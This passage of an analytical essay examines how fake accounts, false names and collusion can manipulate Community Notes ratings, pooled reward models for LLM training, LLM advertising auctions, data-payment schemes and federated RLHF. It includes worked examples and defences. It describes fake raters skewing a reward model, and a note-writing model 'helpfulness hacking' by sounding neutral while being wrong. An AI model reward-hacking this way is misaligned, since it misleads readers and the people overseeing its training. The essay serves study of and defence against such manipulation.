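Requiring four ratings from each side does little to stop this attack, because its accounts already pose as both sides. Searching for accounts that vote together is a greater obstacle, especially if a manipulator reuses accounts. A published note also attracts new ratings from honest people, who may vote it down again. However, the researchers' method for choosing votes was not always the most efficient, so a skilled attacker might need fewer votes. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, so they had a way to deploy the defence but also an interest in how secure the system appears.

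### Suppressing notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people who vote against helpful notes. They ran X's code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Because they had set each note's true quality, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

In one test, dishonest raters voted against helpful notes that leaned towards one side and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 5% of the total, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, while notes from the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate certain kinds of notes, a group of dishonest raters as small as 5% of the total could suppress nine in ten of the targeted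 notes.

X's code includes a filter that removes raters who disagree with the final verdict on more than a third of their ratings. The filter failed once there were enough dishonest raters to change the verdicts, because it was then comparing raters with verdicts the attackers had helped to create. In a test where dishonest raters attacked all helpful notes without coordinating, this happened when they made up about 12% of raters.

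The low end of the 5% to 20% range would be roughly 58,000 people in the real dataset that Truong and colleagues used as a model, which had about 1.15 million raters. That many would be needed to suppress one side's notes across the whole platform, but suppressing a single note takes far fewer. The simulation assumed that dishonest raters could tell which notes were helpful and which side each note favoured, and that every rater's bias fitted on one scale.

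The share of bad notes that got through stayed low in these tests, but the dishonest raters never tried to promote bad notes, so the result does not show how well the algorithm resists promotion.

### Why suppression is easier

Laprevotte compared both attacks on single notes by adding votes from accounts with established rating histories to a reconstruction of X's core algorithm. Each attack had 10,000 target notes.

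| Accounts used, at most | Unpublished notes promoted | Published notes suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Published notes are easy targets partly because many scored only just above the threshold for publication. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the median intercept of notes that X had published was 0.416. Many unpublished notes are much further from that threshold.

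Promoting a note also requires apparent support from both sides, whereas opposition from one side is enough to suppress it. The invented note described earlier, with ten Helpful votes from each side, has an intercept of 0.46. Three Not Helpful votes, all from one side, lower the intercept to 0.39. Those three voters can be real partisans who have never disguised their views and who, unlike members of a bidding ring, have no gain to divide.

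Protecting notes from suppression can make promotion easier. Laprevotte proposes an additional rule that would publish a note if its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X published earlier. The note must still qualify after one hypothetical hostile vote of maximum weight is added. With this rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of its targets instead of 24.4%, but five could promote 17.7% of theirs instead of 4.0%. A stricter version that also removes one supporting vote in the test lowers the 17.7% to 11.9%, but publishes fewer additional notes.

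Another approach gives more influence to raters whose past ratings have closely followed note quality, after allowing for viewpoint. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) multiply i_n by a number for each rater that reflects how closely her ratings have done so. They tested the method on 45 million real ratings, adding groups of 10 to 80 established raters who voted against good notes from the other side. The average squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under the standard formula.

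The method does not guarantee that honest rating is a rater's best strategy. As is usual with track records, a manipulator can build a good one through honest ratings or escape a bad one by opening a new account. New accounts are also a problem for the standard formula, which treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, so their early votes count almost entirely towards a note's quality.

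### Other bridging rules

The exact percentages depend on X's threshold and penalties. The strange effect of Not Helpful votes comes from fitting a line. Under group-aware consensus, if the groups stay the same, another vote against a statement can only lower its score.

Any rule that infers people's viewpoints from their votes, as Polis does, is vulnerable to faked viewpoints. An organiser could instead ask about political views in a questionnaire, but a manipulator can lie there too. Random requests for ratings help whatever the formula, for the same reason that random invitations help in a vote.

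Blocking a principle probably also takes fewer votes than passing one under other bridging rules that require strong support from every group. Suppose a principle needs 70% approval in each of two groups, and 100 people in each have voted. If approval in one group is 75%, eight additional votes against the principle bring it below 70%. If approval is 65%, it takes 17 additional votes in favour to reach 70%. A manipulator can also block the principle by targeting only the group where its support is weakest, but to pass it they need 70% in both groups. Raising the required share therefore makes it harder to create a false consensus, but also makes it easier to block a principle.

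### Training AI models on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using these ratings to train language models to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model predicts how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. The bridging formula turns these predictions into an expected intercept, which is the writing model's reward. Only people would rate the finished notes.

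If the reward were an expected intercept, a thousand votes from one side would count for much less than in ordinary RLHF. But the reward model has to learn what each side likes from accounts that appear to be on that side. If fake conservatives consistently approve of a certain kind of note, the reward model may learn that conservatives like that kind of note, and reward the writer for producing more. A manipulator could then influence notes on posts that none of her accounts had rated. None of the studies of Community Notes described here measured this effect.

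Li and colleagues were more concerned about what the writing model would learn from honest ratings. The model might learn to sound neutral and well sourced while being wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It could also settle on one bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding notes that try something new.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for a model that is trained on citations and predicts which of two papers the scientific community will receive better.

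X has since put part of the idea into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an automated system from X's parent company, SpaceXAI. One of its writing models is a version of Grok, the company's chatbot model, with extra training on what people had found helpful in past notes. The paper describes this training only in general terms, so the reward may not be an expected intercept. Another customised Grok model predicts whether a draft will earn Helpful status and rejects weak drafts. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status.

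An outside evaluation, the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found that among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI-written ones succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human-written ones. Because the verdict comes from raters, these figures can't show whether the AI notes are more accurate or only better at pleasing raters.

Ratings also affect the Community Writer without retraining. Before submitting a draft, it compares the draft with its 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, and rejects drafts that repeat a specific earlier mistake. It checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day based on its recent success rate. The limit is 50 notes at a 10% success rate and 500 at 20%.

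These features save volunteers' time, but they could give a few hostile raters more influence. If those raters voted quickly, they might get a good note deleted before most people saw it. The deleted note would join the list of failures that guides later drafts, and it would still count against the writer's success rate. Miller and colleagues report how accurately the deletion model predicts failure on past ratings, but they don't test it against raters trying to trigger it.

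## Reward models pooled from several organisations

An organisation that submits a reward model scores every answer the shared model might write, so it can have much more influence than a person who votes on one pair of answers. Unlike most labelers, it can also be charged for that influence. Payments make honest bidding the best strategy for a bidder who uses one name, but in many auctions they don't do so for a bidder who uses several. Payments have the same weakness when organisations pay to shape a model.

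### How a provider combines the reward models

In the arrangement that Sun and colleagues study, each organisation *i* reports a reward model and its size in members, w_i. Rewards can't be negative, and the provider requires that each reward model's highest reward, or the sum of its rewards, equals 1. An organisation therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores by ten. Its value for a trained model θ, written v_i(θ), is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The provider trains the model to maximise

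w₁v₁(θ) + … + w_n v_n(θ) − D(θ)

where D is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. A common choice is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, *x* and *y*, which the initial model writes equally often. Let *a* be the total reward that the organisations report for *x*, weighted by size, and let *b* be the total for *y*. If the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1, the trained model writes *x* with probability

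P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A children's hospital gives *x*, a plain and reassuring explanation, a reward of 1, and *y*, a terse one, a reward of 0.5. A surgical centre gives *x* a reward of 0 and *y* a reward of 1. Both organisations have size 1. If both are honest, *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.5, so the model writes *x* 38% of the time and the hospital's average reward is 0.69. If the hospital instead reports a reward of 0 for *y*, the model writes *x* half the time and the hospital's true average reward rises to 0.75.

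Sun and colleagues proved that, without payments, this kind of lie helps an organisation whatever other organisations report, as long as it prefers some answers to others and gives even its least favourite a reward above zero. An organisation that already gives its least favourite answer zero can usually gain by adjusting its other scores.

### What each organisation pays

The remedy is a version of the VCG charge that counts the training penalty as part of the total. Organisation *i* pays

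p_i = [the others' best total without *i*] − [the others' total under the trained model]

where the others' total is the sum of w_j v_j(θ) over every organisation except *i*, minus D(θ). In the example, the children's hospital pays 0.03 if it is honest, which leaves it with 0.66. If it lies, it pays 0.12 and keeps 0.63.

Sun and colleagues proved that each organisation does best by truthfully reporting its reward model and size, whatever the others do, and that an honest organisation never pays more than the trained model is worth to it. With common penalties such as the KL divergence, all payment rules that make honesty optimal for the same training objective must charge an organisation the same amount, apart from a sum that doesn't depend on its own report.

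They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, using existing reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. To save computing time, they trained one model for each quality, blended these models into hybrids, and chose the hybrid with the highest total. The table shows two tests with three groups. Group 1, which values helpfulness, misstates its size while the others are honest.

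| True sizes of the groups | Size group 1 claims | Value to group 1 | Payment | Net gain | Total value less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 (true) | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

In both tests, the group got a model it liked better by overstating its size, but the payment outweighed the benefit. Exaggerating its preferences also never left the group better off than reporting honestly. The experiments don't test false names, because one group misreported under a single name.

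Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to work out what model it would have trained without each organisation. With ten organisations, that means ten more training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare models saved partway through the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty. Alternatively, it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative payments.

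### One hospital under five names

The following calculations, which are not from the paper, apply this payment rule to a case with false names. Northside, a hospital, gives *x* a reward of 1 and *y* a reward of 0. Its only rival, Southside, has the opposite preferences. Both have a true size of 1, and Southside is honest. Northside registers *a* identities, each with the same reward model and a size of 1.

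Putting the formula for P into the training objective gives the highest total the provider can reach:

W(a, b) = ln((e^a + e^b) / 2)

Each Northside identity gets a value of P, so the others' total under the trained model is W(a, 1) − P. Without that identity, their best total would be W(a − 1, 1). The identity therefore pays

W(a − 1, 1) − W(a, 1) + P

With one identity, this is 0.620 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.12. With three, it is 1.620 − 2.434 + 0.881 = 0.067 each, or 0.20 in total. With five, it is 3.355 − 4.325 + 0.982 = 0.012 each, or 0.06 in total. Northside's net gain is P minus the total its identities pay.

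| What Northside reports | P | Total payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name, size 1 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Three names, size 1 each | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Five names, size 1 each | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| One name, falsely claiming size 3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Northside gets the same model whether it uses three names or reports a false size of 3 under one name, but it pays four times as much for the false size. When Northside uses one name, the provider compares the trained model with one trained for Southside alone. Southside's value falls by 0.61, from 0.73 to 0.12, and the training penalty rises by 0.22, so Northside pays 0.83.

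When Northside uses five names, the provider calculates the charge for each by removing only that one. The other four are enough to make the model write *x* 95% of the time, so the fifth lowers Southside's value by only 0.03. It also adds 0.10 to the penalty, but it raises the other four identities' combined value by 0.12. The provider subtracts that 0.12 as a benefit to other organisations, which leaves a charge of 0.01. No single identity is pivotal, meaning that none changes the result much by itself, but together the five cut Southside's value from 0.50 to 0.02. As Northside adds more names, each charge shrinks faster than the number of names grows, so the total charge approaches zero.

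The provider loses too. Its income from the two hospitals falls from 0.24 to 0.07, and it has to calculate six payments instead of two.

An organisation can exploit the rule without lying about its members or preferences. A chain of three hospitals with a true size of 3 would pay 0.83 if it registered under one name. If each hospital registers separately with a size of 1, the provider trains the same model but the chain pays only 0.20.

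False names can backfire if a rival uses them too. If Southside also registers five names, the model again writes *x* half the time, but each side now pays 0.60 for something worth 0.50 to it. Northside could then register four more names, pay 0.11 in total, and keep 0.87. Southside would then have the same reason to add names.

A registration fee for each name would make splitting less attractive. In this example, a fee of 0.15 is just enough to remove Northside's gain from any number of additional names. But an honest hospital facing three opponents would net only 0.08 before the fee, so it would stay out. Sun and colleagues proved that if honest organisations must never lose by taking part, the provider can in some cases add almost nothing to the standard payment. The right fee also depends on the manipulator's stake, as it does when extra votes have a cost.

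### Separate organisations that cooperate

Northside could get the same result without owning the extra names. It could ask two companies with no interest in the model to register and submit copies of its reward model, then refund the 0.07 that each pays. If the provider checked, it would find three separate companies.

Organisations with a real interest in the result can also cooperate. Suppose Eastside, another hospital of size 1, shares Northside's preferences. If all three hospitals are honest, the model writes *x* 73% of the time, and Northside and Eastside each pay 0.11 and keep 0.62. If Northside and Eastside each claim a size of 3, the model writes *x* 99% of the time, and each pays 0.10 and keeps 0.89. They get a model they prefer for slightly less money, much as the two small firms in the radio licence auction won by overbidding together.

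The plan depends on trust, because Eastside does 0.03 better by being honest even when Northside exaggerates as promised. In that case, Northside pays 0.50 and keeps 0.45, while Eastside keeps 0.92.

### Auctions for influence over an answer

Advertisers may want to influence a single reply instead of a model's training. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, propose an auction called MOSAIC for this purpose. When a user asks how to learn an instrument online, for example, a company that offers music lessons and one that sells instruments might both want a mention. The auction has three steps:

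1. A language model writes a set of candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser's reward model scores every candidate.
3. The auction draws one reply at random, favouring those with high total scores and those that the ordinary chatbot would be likely to write.

This pursues the same goal as Sun and colleagues' training rule, but Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG payments. VCG guarantees honesty only if the auctioneer finds the best possible outcome, and a draw from 20 candidates only approximates it. They instead derive payments from the rule for choosing a reply, which makes honesty optimal for any set of candidates. An honest advertiser's expected net gain is

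τ × ln( sum over candidates *y* of exp(r_i(y)/τ) × π₋ᵢ(y) )

where r_i(y) is the advertiser's reward for the reply, π₋ᵢ(y) is the chance that the auction would choose it if the advertiser stayed away, and τ controls how closely the result follows the ordinary chatbot.

The formula takes the list of advertisers as given. Suppose τ is 1 and the ordinary chatbot is equally likely to write either of two candidates, *x* and *y*. An advertiser with Northside's preferences then has a net gain of 0.38 under one name, 0.68 under three and 0.92 under five, as before. Soumalias and colleagues point out that even a sole advertiser has to pay, because it competes with the ordinary chatbot's reply. But without any rival, that advertiser would pay 0.11 under one name and only 0.02 under five.

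Using more names may also affect which replies become candidates. In the version that performed best, advertisers supply short descriptions of themselves, and the model that writes the candidates is told to try to mention them. A company with five names could supply five descriptions.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction that runs again for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes next. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits one bid. In one version, the auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by bid:

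q = (b₁p₁ + … + b_n p_n) / (b₁ + … + b_n)

An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token, and then it pays the lowest bid that would have changed it. Dütting and colleagues assume that everyone knows the advertisers' language models and that no advertiser misreports its model, so an advertiser can manipulate only its bid.

The weights depend only on the total, so splitting a bid between several names lowers the price without changing the text. Suppose an airline bids 2 for one token and a resort bids 1 for another. The airline gets its token two thirds of the time and pays 0.43 on average. If it bids 1 under each of two names, it gets its token equally often and pays 0.14 in total. With four names bidding 0.5 each, it pays 0.06. The price falls for the same reason as in the training game. When one name's bid is removed, the others still support the same token, so each name seems to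 have changed very little.

### When organisations are paid for their data

Some proposals pay organisations for contributing to a model instead of charging them for influence. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of false names in many settings, including data sharing for machine learning, file sharing and promotional rewards.

A common way to divide the money is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a contributor improves the model on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use a simple example to show that a contributor can gain by using false names. Two organisations hold data that are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each receives one half. If the first splits its data between two names, and both parts are needed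 along with the second organisation's data, each of the three names receives one third. The first organisation's share therefore rises from one half to two thirds, although the data haven't changed. They conclude that no payment rule can match the Shapley values of the registered names and also be false-name-proof.

In Burnat and Davidson's simulations with eight data providers, splitting a dataset between three names multiplied the owner's payment by 1.60. Adding copies of the data raised this to 1.74. Burnat and Davidson then grouped near-identical examples and paid for each group only once. This reduced the multiple for copied data to 0.96, so the owner earned slightly less than by being honest. When the dataset was split without copies, the multiple was still 1.61, because nothing in the data linked the three names. It fell to 1.00 only when the payment system was given the true owner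 of each dataset.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call clean splitting a "shell company attack" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They propose calculating a Shapley value for each data point and paying each organisation the sum of the values for its points. Dividing a fixed dataset between subsidiaries then doesn't change the total payment. Burnat and Davidson note that this doesn't cover owners who add copies or altered versions of their data.

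A reward model is harder to divide in this way. The provider of a shared model could count members instead of data points. But an organisation can invent members, so the provider would have to verify them.

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction in which a developer buys data from institutions such as hospitals and publishers. The auction ranks each institution by its asking price divided by the quality and usefulness of its data. The paper reports that the design resists misreporting and collusion, and it also limits how much of the reward each provider can receive. But the model starts from a fixed list of providers, and an owner who appears on that list as three providers can receive up to three times the limit.

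### Fake participants in federated training

In federated learning, participants keep their data private and send a central server only what it needs to improve a shared model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. In its setup, which involves no payments, the server sends each group the model's latest answers, the group scores them with its own reward model, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

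Srewa and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores, and each responds differently to an additional name:

- With an average, every name adds one more share of influence.
- With the minimum, copies add nothing, but one false group that gives zero to every answer its owner dislikes decides the reward for all of them.
- With their adaptive rule, groups that the model has served badly so far receive more weight.

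The adaptive rule lets an organisation gain influence even under one name. Each group's weight is proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where *h* is its average past score. If a group reports every score 0.3 lower than the truth, its ranking of the answers stays the same, but its weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e³ (about 20). The server uses these weights only when the groups' scores differ enough. *APPA* (2026) develops a similar rule and reports that it improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. Both papers aim at fairness between groups that report honestly.

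Older work on federated learning did consider fake participants, known as Sybils. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a well-known defence called FoolsGold. Participants train the shared model on their own data and send their changes to the server. FoolsGold compares each participant's history of changes with everyone else's and gives less weight to those that closely resemble another's. It assumes that Sybils send similar changes because they serve the same goal, and that at least one participant is honest.

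Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that FoolsGold resisted Sybils much better than plain averaging in a small system. It scaled poorly because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. It was also a weak defence in decentralised learning, where there is no central server and participants see only their neighbours' changes. Their own method, SybilWall, adds a way for participants to pass on information about more distant participants. Against SybilWall, attackers with few Sybils succeeded more often than attackers with many, so creating more identities no longer helped.

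A similarity test is less suitable for reward models. Like a rule that discounts labelers who vote alike, it would penalise hospitals that honestly agree. A manipulator could also disguise the copies. Suppose three identities each give a reward of 1 to *x* and to one other answer, which differs for each identity and which the model almost never writes. The standard similarity measure between any two of them falls from 1 to 0.5, but together they still push the model towards *x* almost as strongly.

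Other defences limit the influence of unusual scores. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which independent computers run language models and others, called evaluators, score the output from 0 to 10. In the paper's tests, taking the median score, or dropping the extremes before averaging, resisted manipulation better than a simple average. But if one owner runs 30% of a large pool of evaluators and the network picks five at random, the owner has a majority, and so controls the median, about 16% of the time.

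Tian and colleagues also adjust each evaluator's weight according to how far its score is from the consensus. An evaluator gains weight whenever the gap is less than five points, so one that always scores four points too high would gain weight, though more slowly than an accurate one. The maximum weight applies to each evaluator separately, so an owner with ten evaluators can have ten times the maximum.

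### How close this is to practice

Sun and colleagues simulated the groups in their experiments. Srewa and colleagues treated each country in an opinion survey as a group and trained a small model to predict its answers. Soumalias and colleagues invented their advertisers, and Dütting and colleagues demonstrated their auction with a fictitious airline and resort. None of these papers describes a working service in which rival organisations submit reward models to train one shared model. The splitting calculations therefore identify a flaw in proposed designs rather than measure existing abuse.

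In practice, a pool of this kind would probably be small. Ten hospitals that share a model would sign contracts and invoice each other, so an invented hospital would be much easier to notice than a fake account in a public poll. The more likely risks are that real organisations register their subsidiaries separately or coordinate with each other. An advertising auction open to thousands of companies would be more exposed.

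### Ownership rules and contracts

The simplest check is to admit only registered legal entities. This keeps out names that exist only as email addresses, but a company can still enter under several names by setting up subsidiaries. If one unit of value in the earlier example is worth $1 million to Northside, moving from one name to five gains it about $540,000, which could be far more than the subsidiaries cost to set up.

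A stronger rule would require every participant to disclose who controls it. The provider would then combine entities under common control into one participant before calculating payments, so the chain of three hospitals would pay 0.83 however many of them registered. Burnat and Davidson likewise suggest linking accounts and checking customers' identities to catch clean splits.

The provider would still have to decide what counts as control. Two chains might each own half of a third hospital, or one foundation might fund several clinics without owning any. A software supplier might write the reward models for all its customers. If the rule applied only above 50% ownership, owners could avoid it by keeping their stake at 49%.

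The contract could also fix each organisation's weight in advance, using something the provider can check, such as the number of patients treated. Organisations could then no longer invent members, and splitting an organisation would divide its weight instead of multiplying it. But fixed weights alone don't restore honesty. Suppose the three-hospital chain has a total weight of 3, gives *x* a reward of 1 and *y* a reward of 0.5, and faces Southside. The table shows its net gain.

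| How the chain registers | Honest about *y* | Claims *y* is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One name, weight 3 | 2.16 | 1.99 |
| Three names, weight 1 each | 2.34 | 2.62 |

The chain does better to be honest when it takes part under one name, but under three names it pays so little that exaggerating becomes worthwhile again. The provider therefore needs to fix the chain's weight and also send it one joint bill.

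A cap on each owner's share of the total weight limits the damage if some false sizes or exaggerated preferences go undetected. If no owner can have more than half, Northside's weight can at most equal Southside's, and the model writes *x* no more than half the time. A cap on each name would achieve nothing, so this rule also depends on knowing who the owners are. The cap also restricts honest organisations, so a chain that treats three quarters of a city's patients would have only half the say in the city's model.

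Contracts can add penalties for hidden ownership, but these have to be large if detection is unlikely. Northside gains 0.54 by using five names. If the provider has a one-in-ten chance of discovering them, the penalty has to exceed 5.4, which is more than five times the most the model could be worth to Northside.

These ownership rules don't stop Northside and Eastside from cooperating, because they really are separate. Fixed weights prevent them from overstating their sizes, but they can still agree to exaggerate their preferences. The provider could forbid such agreements in the contract and look for reward models that change in the same way at the same time. As with votes, though, similar reports don't prove collusion.
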